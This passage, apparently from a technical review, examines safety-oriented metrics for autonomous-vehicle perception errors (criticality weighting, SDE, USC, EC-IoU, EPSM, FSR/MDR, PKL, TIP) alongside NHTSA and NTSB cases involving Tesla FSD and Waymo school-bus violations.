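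Multiplying penalties can also give a vehicle a higher score for stopping early than for finishing the route. If a vehicle runs one red light per kilometre on a 10 km route, it gets 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8, for finishing. If it stops after 3 km, it gets 30 × 0.7³, or 10.3. Researchers comparing systems therefore need infractions per kilometre as well as the score. They also need a way to tell causes apart, because running a red light carries the same penalty whether perception misread the light or the planner failed to respond to it.

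### Traffic violations with Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The largest official investigation of such violations is NHTSA's preliminary evaluation PE25012 of Tesla's FSD, which opened on 7 October 2025 and covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports fell into three groups, with some overlap. The crash reports in the table are those that a standing NHTSA order requires companies to file.

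| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an intersection on red | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some drivers said that FSD had failed to detect the signal correctly or had displayed the wrong colour, which points to a perception error. But in at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive on. It may have misread the light after stopping, matched a green light to the wrong lane, or made a planning error despite reading the light correctly. Several incidents occurred at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that a local factor, such as the layout or map data, contributed. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there.

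By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how FSD classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether the classification was correct, whether FSD's perception conflicted with the map, and what manoeuvre it planned. These details could show whether a violation came from a misread light or a planning error, which the complaints alone can't show.

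Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 4 March, gave the company until 13 April to answer the questions about its tests and software changes. The case was then still a preliminary evaluation. Electrek describes it as separate from the investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which NHTSA upgraded that month.

NHTSA is also deciding whether to investigate speeding in active school zones, under a petition it opened on 9 October 2026. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis and lists four reported incidents and no crashes. The agency has not identified a cause. The robustness value for this rule is the speed limit minus the vehicle's speed, so driving at 30 mph in an active 20 mph zone gives −10 mph.

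### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo robotaxi approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the vehicle stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side. It went past the extended stop arm and near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25013 on 17 October.

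Reports from Austin, Texas, soon followed. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo on 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents that the city's school district had documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses picked up and dropped off children. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service because it considered its recent software fixes sufficient.

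NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, describes vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while it was still signalling. The software had a feature to keep the vehicle from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified the vehicle as being in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the vehicle drove on. Waymo's explanation doesn't involve an unseen stop arm.

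The error therefore arose in prediction, and the planner then gave the wrong rule priority. An STL formula for the school-bus rule would still have detected the violation, because it depends only on the true state of the stop arm and the vehicle's movement. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour, and it had updated every vehicle by 17 November.

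A different chain of events led to a violation in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the case (HWY26FH007). An unoccupied Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Three cars travelling the same way as the bus then passed it in the next lane. The Waymo vehicle sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the software: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

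The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No" after another car had passed. The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. No crash occurred.

The vehicle's perception was not the sole cause of this violation. The vehicle had stopped, and its question suggests that the software had recognised a possible school bus but was unsure about the signals. The planner then acted on the assistant's wrong answer, which had the same effect as a perception error. Better perception might still have made the question unnecessary. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is too strong, because the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. The article also reports that Waymo was working with the school district to test how stop-arm lights look in different conditions.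 Human drivers committed most of the thousands of stop-arm violations that the district recorded that school year.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed PE25013, which the query replaces. The query will examine whether the 2025 software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is weak evidence that the violations have stopped, because a vehicle can pass a school bus illegally without getting a citation.

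## Metrics that score a perception error by geometry and motion

mAP and NDS count a missed car the same wherever it is. Several research groups have proposed metrics that also use the object's position and motion relative to the ego vehicle. These metrics need ground truth, meaning the true position, size and speed of every object, but they don't need a planner. Engineers can therefore apply them to any recording with detailed enough annotations.

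### Weighting by distance or time to collision

The simplest approach gives nearby objects more weight. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) computes precision and recall with each object weighted by 1/d³, where d is the distance ahead plus the distance to the side. An object with a d of 10 m counts eight times as much as one with a d of 20 m.

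In the earlier example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s with a stopped car 45 m ahead in its lane. Suppose there is also a harmless parked car 20 m ahead and 25 m to the side. Both cars have a d of 45 m, so under this weighting, missing either one counts as equally serious.

TTC distinguishes the two cars if the calculation checks whether the ego vehicle's path meets each car. The ego vehicle would reach the stopped car in 3 seconds and never reach the parked one. But a car that will pass half a metre away at high speed isn't on a collision course, so it has no TTC and gets no weight in a TTC-weighted metric, even though a small change in either vehicle's path could cause a crash.

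### The object criticality model

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, combine distance and time. They assume that the ego vehicle and the object both keep their current velocity, then calculate three quantities: the distance between them now, the distance at their closest pass, and the time until that pass. Each quantity x becomes a score between 0 and 1:

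κ = max(0, 1 − (x/Z)²)

Z is a limit that the user sets, beyond which the score is 0. The object's overall criticality is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance) × (1 − κ_pass) × (1 − κ_time)

One of their illustrations uses limits of 30 m for distance, 20 m for the closest pass and 8 seconds for time. With these limits, the two cars on the street score as follows:

| Quantity | Stopped car | Score | Parked car | Score |
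|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 45 m | 0 | 32 m | 0 |
| Distance at closest pass | 0 m | 1 | 25 m | 0 |
| Time to closest pass | 3 s | 0.86 | 1.3 s | 0.97 |
| Overall criticality | | 1 | | 0.97 |

The parked car scores almost as high as the stopped one because the formula gives a high result whenever any one score is high. Ceccarelli and Montecchi chose this so that low scores could not average out a high one. The drawback is that a closest pass only 1.3 seconds away counts as critical even if the vehicles will be 25 m apart. Multiplying the pass and time scores instead would give 0.86 for the stopped car and 0 for the parked one. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), which uses the same model, calls the combination linear, but the original formula, shown above, is a product.

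The model can also give an object too little weight. If an object has exactly the ego vehicle's velocity, the closest pass has no defined time, and the model sets both the pass and time scores to 0. With the limits above, a car 35 m ahead at matching speed gets no weight, although it could brake at any moment.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi use these weights in new versions of precision and recall. A phantom lowers precision by its criticality, and a missed object lowers recall by its criticality:

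weighted recall = Σ κ′ (detected objects) / Σ κ (all real objects)

The symbol κ′ denotes criticality calculated from the detector's own estimates of position and speed. A detector that underestimates the distance to the cars it finds can therefore partly offset a missed car in its score.

They compared nine detectors on cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of limits. Of these, 567 ranked the detectors differently from ordinary average precision when a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the real car, and 1,425 did when it could be up to 4 m away. Many of these changes involve detectors that were nearly tied. In one setting at 4 m, the best detector under the ordinary score led another by 0.889 to 0.886 but trailed it by 0.926 to 0.929 under the weighted score. The experiment included no driving, so it can't show which ranking better reflects safety.

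### Equal overlap, unequal danger

Weights on whole objects don't capture errors in the position of a detected object. Many benchmarks measure those errors by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU doesn't depend on where the ego vehicle is.

Suppose a stopped car 4.5 m long is straight ahead, with its rear 10 m away. Two detectors draw a box of the correct size, but one places it 0.5 m too near and the other 0.5 m too far. Each box overlaps the true box along 4 m of their combined 5 m length, so both have an IoU of 0.80. The far box is more dangerous, because overestimating the distance can make the ego vehicle stop too late.

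Deng and colleagues, most of whom worked at Waymo, proposed the support distance error (SDE). It compares the true and predicted distances to the nearest edge of the object, once along the ego vehicle's heading and once sideways. A positive error means the predicted shape sticks out towards the ego vehicle's path, and a negative error means it leaves part of the object uncovered. But by default, SDE is the larger of the two absolute errors, so both boxes in the example have an SDE of 0.5 m.

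Even without the sign, SDE was more informative than IoU about collisions. Deng and colleagues enlarged the ego vehicle's outline by 80% and checked which objects overlapped it, once using the objects' true shapes and once using boxes from a detector called PV-RCNN. Mean IoU was 0.90 whether or not the two checks agreed. Mean SDE was 11 cm when they agreed and 16 cm when they didn't. Some of this error arises because boxes don't fit the rounded corners of cars. Within 5 m, even the annotators' boxes had a mean SDE of 6 cm.

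Changing the metric also changed which detector scored higher. Under IoU-based average precision, PV-RCNN led PointPillars by 0.797 to 0.720. When Deng and colleagues used SDE and the 1/d³ weights, PointPillars was slightly ahead, by 0.817 to 0.808.

Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) distinguishes between placing an object too near and placing it too far away. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) requires that the predicted box, seen from the ego vehicle, cover the whole object and be no farther away than the object. In the 2026 version by Liao and colleagues, the USC score is the share of the object's outline that the box covers in the forward view, multiplied by an average ratio of true to predicted distance that cannot exceed 1.

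In the example, the near box covers the whole car and gets a USC of 1. The far box looks 10/10.5 times as wide and as tall, and its distance ratio is also 10/10.5. Its USC is therefore (10/10.5)³, or about 0.86, assuming the viewpoint is lower than the car's roof.

A detector could get a perfect USC score by placing every box directly in front of the ego vehicle, which would then never move. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this loophole. USC therefore has to be used alongside an accuracy score, and NDS-USC averages it with NDS. USC also can't distinguish between boxes that meet both requirements.

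Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, offer a more gradual measure. Ego-centric IoU gives each point of the true box a weight of (ρ_centre/ρ)^α, where ρ is the point's distance from the ego vehicle and ρ_centre is that of the box's centre. With G as the true box and P as the predicted one,

EC-IoU = weighted area(P ∩ G) / (weighted area(G) + area(P) − area(P ∩ G))

P ∩ G is the area that the boxes share. With α = 2, and distance measured only along the road, a strip of the car from x₁ to x₂ metres away has a weighted length of 12.25² × (1/x₁ − 1/x₂), where 12.25 m is the distance to the car's centre. The whole car has a weighted length of 4.66 m. The near box covers the part of the car from 10 to 14 m, which has a weighted length of 4.29 m, and the far box covers the part from 10.5 to 14.5 m, which has a weighted length of 3.94 m. Each box also extends 0.5 m outside the car, so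 the denominator is 4.66 + 0.5 = 5.16 m, and the scores are 4.29/5.16 for the near box and 3.94/5.16 for the far box.

| Measure | Box 0.5 m too near | Box 0.5 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SDE | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| SDE with its sign | +0.5 m | −0.5 m |
| USC | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| EC-IoU (α = 2) | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The difference between the two boxes' EC-IoU scores shrinks with distance. If the car's rear is 50 m away, the same boxes score 0.81 and 0.79. This makes sense for small errors, because later measurements have time to correct them. But EC-IoU does not include speed, and 50 m leaves much less time on a motorway than on a city street.

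EC-IoU, the weighting behind SparseDrive's lower collision rate, also revealed a weakness in detectors that add data from roadside sensors. Liao and colleagues tested one at an intersection near Munich. For objects visible to the ego vehicle, adding roadside lidar to the vehicle's own raised the ordinary detection score from 57.0 to 67.5. With EC-IoU as the matching rule, the score rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the ego vehicle.

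### EPSM: one score for objects and lanes

None of these box scores reflects how badly a collision would hurt someone. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, accounted for this with the estimated impact speed and whether the missed object was a vehicle or an unprotected person. In one scene from KITTI, a public dataset recorded in Germany, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no phantoms. Its precision was 100% and its recall 56%, but its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist whom the ego vehicle could have hit at a deadly speed. The researchers had raised the speeds in the scene to create that danger.

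Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, developed this into a score that covers both objects and lanes. It runs from 0, for a high risk of death, to 1, for a high probability of safety. Each object has a criticality C, which depends partly on TTC:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at 1 second, 0.18 at 3 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Similar curves cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and the highest value counts. A pedestrian moving at normal walking speed has a C of 1 within about 5 or 6 m, because people on foot can change direction suddenly.

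The severity I comes from statistical models of real crashes. For a 40-year-old pedestrian struck at 50 km/h, the model gives an 80% chance of death or serious injury, which converts to a severity of 0.64. Each missed object has a weight w = C × I, and the object score is

S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + the other weights) / (16C₀ + 4C₁ + the other criticalities)

The worst case counts 16 times and the next worst four times, so that one dangerous miss still lowers the score sharply when there are many easy detections. Suppose a detector finds nine objects with a criticality of 0 and misses that pedestrian, whose criticality is 1. Recall is 0.9, but S_obj is 1 − (16 × 0.64)/16, or 0.36.

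The lane score considers how far ahead the system detects the lane and how far the detected centre line strays from the true one. If the line strays too far, the score also depends on how fast a collision with oncoming traffic would be. EPSM combines the two scores with a formula that favours the worse one:

S = 1 − (((1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2)^(1/5)

An object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.4 give a combined score of 0.48, below their average of 0.65. A final adjustment lowers the score further if the system misplaces the lane and a missed object lies inside the misplaced lane, because the vehicle may steer towards something it hasn't detected.

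Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 scenarios (4,995 frames) from DeepAccident, a simulated dataset. In every scenario, the ego vehicle collided with another object. They replaced real detectors with statistical models that produced realistic misses and position errors. Each F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Score | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| F1, objects | 0.974 | 0.800 |
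| F1, lanes | 0.869 | 0.800 |
| EPSM object score | 0.697 | 0.019 |
| EPSM lane score | 0.542 | 0.000 |
| EPSM combined score | 0.552 | 0.012 |

The two scores have different scales, so the gap between 0.974 and 0.552 is weaker evidence than it looks. A clearer comparison comes from a scenario in which the simulated detector missed a car approaching from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

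This confirms that EPSM responds to dangerous misses as its designers intended, but it doesn't show that a low score predicts a crash, because the collisions in DeepAccident happen regardless of what the simulated detector finds.

### Measuring errors as braking and steering effort

Kaul and colleagues express each perception error as the braking or steering needed to avoid the object, which has a physical meaning that a score of 0.55 lacks on its own. They follow each missed or phantom object across frames and give it a single value, so a car missed for 20 consecutive frames counts as one error.

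For phantoms, they use False Speed Reduction (FSR):

FSR = duration of the phantom × average required deceleration

The required-deceleration formula gives the deceleration in each frame. Duration can affect the FSR more than intensity does. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom that lasted 12 seconds and required 1.46 m/s² had an FSR of 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds, and its FSR was 9.5 m/s.

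FSR is better understood as a penalty than as a forecast of lost speed. It multiplies the average deceleration over the frames that require braking by the duration of all the frames. If a phantom lasts 10 seconds and requires 2 m/s² in a quarter of its frames, its FSR is 20 m/s, although braking in only those frames would reduce the car's speed by 5 m/s. The highest FSR on nuScenes was 200 m/s, which is faster than any road car can travel.

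For missed objects, the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the hardest braking required at any moment during the miss, capped at 10 m/s². Unlike the basic formula, it accounts for the object's acceleration. Suppose the ego vehicle is moving at 15 m/s and a missed car 10 m ahead is moving at 10 m/s. With a 0.3-second delay, the basic formula gives 1.5 m/s². If the car ahead is also braking at 2 m/s², the required deceleration is 3.9 m/s².

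Steering can sometimes avoid an object more easily than braking. Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the sideways acceleration needed to clear the object in time:

LEA = 2 × sideways distance still needed / (time to collision − reaction time)²

Two cars 1.8 m wide with a 0.5 m safety margin need 2.3 m between their centres. For the stopped car 45 m ahead, the ordinary TTC of 3 seconds leaves 2.7 seconds to steer, so LEA is 4.6/2.7², or 0.6 m/s². Kaul and colleagues use an earlier collision time, here 2.1 seconds, which allows for either vehicle speeding up or slowing down. This raises LEA to 1.4 m/s². Neither figure depends on whether the next lane is free.

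They sort the results into four bands:

| Severity | MDR (m/s²) | FSR (m/s) | LEA (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Below 2 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Moderate | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Critical | 4 to 6 | 2.5 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Imminent | Above 6 | Above 5 | Above 4 |

The MDR bands range from comfortable to emergency braking. An FSR of 5 m/s exceeds the false-activation criterion in Euro NCAP's tests of automatic emergency braking, which Kaul and colleagues give as a speed loss of about 3.5 m/s.

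### The reachability filter

FSR and MDR use only the distance along the ego vehicle's heading, so they need a separate check for whether a collision is possible. Kaul and colleagues use reachability analysis, which estimates all the positions a vehicle could reach within set limits on its acceleration. They represent those positions τ seconds ahead as an ellipse, centred where the vehicle would be if it kept its current velocity:

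half-length = L/2 + τ² × (a_max − a_min)/4

half-width = W/2 + τ² × a_side/2

L and W are the vehicle's length (4.5 m) and width (1.8 m). The acceleration limits are 2 m/s² for speeding up (a_max), −3 m/s² for braking (a_min) and 2 m/s² sideways (a_side). The ellipse is 7 m long and 3.8 m wide after one second, and 67 m long and 52 m wide after five seconds. An object passes the filter if its ellipse overlaps the ego vehicle's at any time within those five seconds.

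The ellipses are so large that 98% of missed tracks and 93% of phantom tracks on nuScenes passed the filter. The filter also uses no map, so it doesn't account for whether a vehicle is in another lane or on another road. The parked car 20 m ahead and 25 m to the side would pass. MDR would then treat the car as straight ahead and assign it 7.3 m/s², which is in the highest severity band.

Kaul and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether the vehicles' boxes overlap. Only 2% of missed tracks and 1% of phantom tracks passed. The filter removes most irrelevant objects, but it can also remove a car that would become dangerous only by changing lanes or braking.

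### Results on nuScenes and Argoverse 2

Kaul and colleagues compared AB3DMOT, CenterPoint and BEVFusion on both datasets and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below the chosen thresholds. For missed objects on nuScenes, 70% to 84% of tracks were in the safe MDR band. A count of all errors therefore greatly overstates how many would require a strong response.

The count can also favour the wrong system, as the figures for cars on nuScenes show:

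| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tracks | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Mean FSR | 1.66 m/s | 0.99 m/s | 1.37 m/s |
| Total FSR | 60,242 m/s | 39,955 m/s | 4,723 m/s |
| Missed tracks with an MDR of at least 4 m/s² | 696 | 764 | 919 |
| Total MDR | 7,550 m/s² | 8,247 m/s² | 9,766 m/s² |

AB3DMOT produced about 10% fewer phantom tracks than CenterPoint, but its total FSR was about 50% higher because its phantoms required more braking or lasted longer. BEVFusion had by far the lowest total FSR but the highest total MDR. Choosing between BEVFusion and the others would require deciding how much unnecessary braking to accept to avoid one dangerous miss.

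The order of AB3DMOT and CenterPoint was reversed on Argoverse 2, where total FSR for cars was 5,315 m/s for AB3DMOT and 12,025 m/s for CenterPoint. Argoverse 2 has different traffic scenes and ten annotated frames a second instead of two, which reveals many more short-lived phantoms. A ranking from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how two systems compare in general.

Kaul and colleagues also checked whether their metrics identify errors that TTC does not. Of 3,237 missed tracks with an MDR above 3 m/s², 42% never had a TTC below 2 seconds. Some of these may be dangerous misses that a TTC threshold would exclude, but others are probably objects that the ego vehicle would never have hit. The rankings of misses by MDR and by required deceleration at constant speed had a correlation of only 0.30. With the stricter filter, the correlation rose to 0.68, which suggests that irrelevant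 objects explain much of the difference.

About 90% of the missed-car tracks with a critical MDR on nuScenes lay off the ego vehicle's path, meaning that they never came within 1.75 m of it sideways. Their median sideways distance was more than 20 m. The three systems had 2,379 critical tracks in total, so only about 240 involved a car near the path. The absolute numbers are therefore upper limits, but the comparison between systems is still useful because all three went through the same filter.

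Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics to find errors worth examining, not to certify that a system is safe. A filter that used the map or the planned route could remove many of the irrelevant cases, but it could not show whether a planner would have braked, steered or carried on safely despite the error.

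## Metrics that score a perception error by the planner's response

The most direct way to test whether a perception error would change a vehicle's behaviour is to run a planner twice on the same moment, once with the true objects and once with the perceived ones, and compare the outputs. In the equation R = DP(W + E), this means comparing DP(W + E) with DP(W). The test is still open-loop, but the score takes the driving policy into account.

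### The planning KL-divergence

Philion and colleagues built the best-known metric of this kind, the planning KL-divergence (PKL). Their planner doesn't output a single path. For each moment in the next few seconds, it gives every place the vehicle might be a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

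P is the set of probabilities that the planner computes from the true objects, Q is the set it computes from the perceived objects, and the sum covers every place x. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical, and it is measured in nats.

The derivation starts from a broader question: how much would one vehicle's faulty perception change the future positions of everyone in the scene? To make this calculable, Philion and colleagues assume that nobody receives new information during the next few seconds and that everyone therefore moves independently. The probability of the whole scene is then a product with one factor per road user. Only the ego vehicle's factor differs between P and Q, so all the others cancel in the ratio P/Q. A further assumption, that the vehicle's positions at different moments are independent, splits the remaining factor by time. The logarithm turns that product into a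 sum:

PKL = Σ D(P_t ‖ Q_t), added up over the moments t

These assumptions exclude the reactions of other road users. If the ego vehicle would cut in front of a car it failed to detect, PKL does not account for whether the other driver could brake.

Take the street with the stopped car again, and reduce the planner's output to two options. With the true objects, the planner brakes with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1. If perception misses the stopped car, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and the divergence is

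0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats

If perception instead misses the car parked 25 m to the side, the probabilities might shift only to 0.88 and 0.12, which gives 0.002 nats. mAP and NDS score these two misses the same.

The planner is a neural network that represents the scene from above as a grid of 0.3 m cells, reaching 60 m ahead, 17 m behind and 38.5 m to each side. Its input consists of three map layers (pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks) and the object boxes from five moments over the past two seconds. It outputs the probability that the car will be in each cell, at quarter-second steps up to four seconds ahead. Philion and colleagues trained it to predict where cars actually went, using 1.2 million trajectories from nuScenes. On new recordings, its most likely position was 1.27 m from the true one on average, and was in exactly the right cell 19% of the time.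 They claim only that the planner is good enough to rank errors sensibly.

### Does the ranking make sense?

Several experiments suggest that planning KL-divergence (PKL) is higher for perception errors that matter more to driving. When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the detections, PKL rose more if the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) barely changed. When they placed a phantom 1 m square at one grid position after another, PKL was highest along the ego vehicle's most likely path.

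Philion and colleagues also looked for the moments when MEGVII, a leading detector of the time, did worst and best. In the worst, a false detection right in front of the ego vehicle made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards, so the planner predicted that the ego vehicle would stop instead of driving on. In the best, MEGVII falsely detected several pedestrians, but the ego vehicle was waiting at a traffic light and would not have moved anyway. They point out that a robotaxi looking for its passenger would still need to detect people on the pavement correctly.

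Paid online workers watched pairs of two-second animations of the same scene with different perception errors and judged which errors were more dangerous. The comparison used 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed. Across 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

This is decent but limited evidence that PKL fits common sense better than NDS does. The errors were artificial, consisting of small random shifts in position, size and heading, a 5% chance of missing each object, and exactly one phantom per frame. NDS is designed for a whole dataset, so the researchers had to approximate it for single scenes. Some workers also misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object", apparently taking a phantom for a real obstacle.

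### PKL and mAP on the nuScenes leaderboard

Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, computed PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The team included two of PKL's inventors. Across all entries, the rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93, so a detector that was much better on one was nearly always better on the other. Among detectors with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation fell to 0.47. Some fall is expected when the detectors are more alike, but a developer would be choosing between these detectors, and PKL would rank them noticeably differently from mAP.

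The two metrics also reacted differently to driving conditions. The table gives the median PKL (lower is better) and the mAP (higher is better) of Noah, a lidar-based entry:

| Conditions | Median PKL | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Rain | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Night | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Ego vehicle stationary | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Ego vehicle at 2 to 4 m/s | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| Ego vehicle at 10 to 12 m/s | 0.26 | 0.70 |

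At night, Noah's mAP fell sharply, yet its PKL improved. Guo and colleagues suggest that emptier streets make planning easier, so errors have less effect. Even if that is true of the recorded nights, the better PKL doesn't show that a detector with an mAP of 0.39 is safe on a busy street after dark. An average PKL depends heavily on how demanding the recorded traffic was, so averages are comparable only when they come from the same recordings.

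The planner's limitations also affect the scores. It receives no route, so at an intersection it has no information about whether the vehicle is about to turn left or right. Guo and colleagues recommend adding the route. They also surrounded the ego vehicle with phantom cars 3 m away and found that PKL was higher with 10 cars (217) than with 30 (179). The planner may still have searched for a path between 10 cars but planned to stay still among 30.

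### The same score for a crash and a needless stop

PKL measures how much a perception error changes the plan but does not account for the consequences. In the example above, missing the stopped car lowered the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.1, for a PKL of 1.76 nats. If perception instead reports a phantom object in a clear lane, the probability of braking rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The formula then contains the same two terms in the opposite order, so PKL is again 1.76 nats, although the missed car risks a crash at 15 m/s and the phantom causes a needless stop.

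This affects the choice of confidence threshold. Guo and colleagues tried different thresholds for cars and found that Noah's PKL was lowest, at 0.64, with a threshold of 0.5. It was 2.02 with no threshold and 3.60 with a threshold of 0.9. The safest threshold is probably lower than the one that minimises PKL, because a collision is usually far worse than an unneeded stop. Kaul and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring phantoms and misses separately.

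Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in behaviour is a poor guide to the harm it causes. A phantom traffic cone can send a vehicle on a wide but harmless detour, while a small error about a real cone can shift the path slightly and make the vehicle hit it. They add that manoeuvres the vehicle would almost never choose can dominate PKL. If the probability of one such manoeuvre falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, that alone contributes 0.01 × ln(10,000), or 0.09 nats, more than 40 times the score for missing the parked car.

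### Expected utility

Li and Yang, who worked at the self-driving company QCraft, propose to look inside the planner instead of at its output. Many planners give each action a utility, a number for how good the action would be in a given state of the world. They then choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average over the possible states, weighted by their perceived probabilities:

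expected utility of action a = p₁ × U_a(1) + p₂ × U_a(2) + …

A sum of products like this is an inner product, written ⟨p, U_a⟩, where p is the list of probabilities and U_a the list of utilities. This allows a geometric treatment in which both lists are vectors. If a* is the best action given the true state of the world, the planner's preference for a* over another action a is ⟨p, ΔU⟩, where ΔU = U_a* − U_a. If perception supplies the probabilities q instead of p, the preference changes by

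⟨q − p, ΔU⟩

The error q − p has a part parallel to ΔU and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has zero inner product with ΔU, so it cannot affect the choice between the two actions. Li and Yang call the perpendicular part the planning-invariant error and the parallel part the planning-critical error.

In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle 2 m wide is in the middle of a 6 m road, with a cone on a line across the road ahead. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is in the vehicle's path and 0 otherwise, and braking hard always has a utility of −5. The cone is actually 2 to 3 m left of centre, so driving on is better by 5. Perception places it 0 to 1 m left of centre, which makes braking appear better by 5. Measured by squared length, a third of this error is planning-critical and two thirds is planning-invariant. If perception had instead placed the cone 2 to 3 m right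 of centre, the position error would have been 5 m instead of 2 m, but all of it would have been planning-invariant, because the cone would still have been outside the vehicle's path.

Li and Yang's metric, TIP, measures how much a perception error reduces the planner's preference for the best action over each alternative, and uses the largest reduction as the score. A score of 0 means no reduction, and larger reductions give more negative scores.

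### A worked case

Suppose continuing has a utility of 1 if the road is clear and −100 if it is blocked, and braking always has a utility of −1. If the probability that the road is blocked is p, the expected utility of continuing is (1 − p) − 100p, or 1 − 101p. The planner continues only if this exceeds −1, so p must be below 2/101, or about 2%.

If the true chance is 0.5 and the perception system outputs 0.3, the expected utility of continuing rises from −49.5 to −29.3, and the planner brakes either way. An error one tenth that size can change the decision. If the true chance is 0.03 and the system outputs 0.01, the expected utility of continuing rises from −2.03 to −0.01, and the planner wrongly continues.

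The last column of the table gives the utility lost, which is the true expected utility of the best action minus the true expected utility of the action the planner chooses.

| True chance of an obstacle | Perceived chance | Decision with true chance | Decision with perceived chance | TIP | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Brake | Brake | −20.2 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | Brake | Continue | −2.02 | 1.03 |
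| 1 (missed obstacle) | 0 | Brake | Continue | −101 | 99 |
| 0 (phantom) | 1 | Continue | Brake | −101 | 2 |

TIP gives the harmless error in the first row a score ten times worse than the error that changes the decision. Both errors have a planning-critical part because both reduce the preference for braking, but in the first row that preference was so strong that reducing it doesn't change the decision. A planning-critical error is therefore one that shifts the planner's preference for a decision, whether or not the decision changes.

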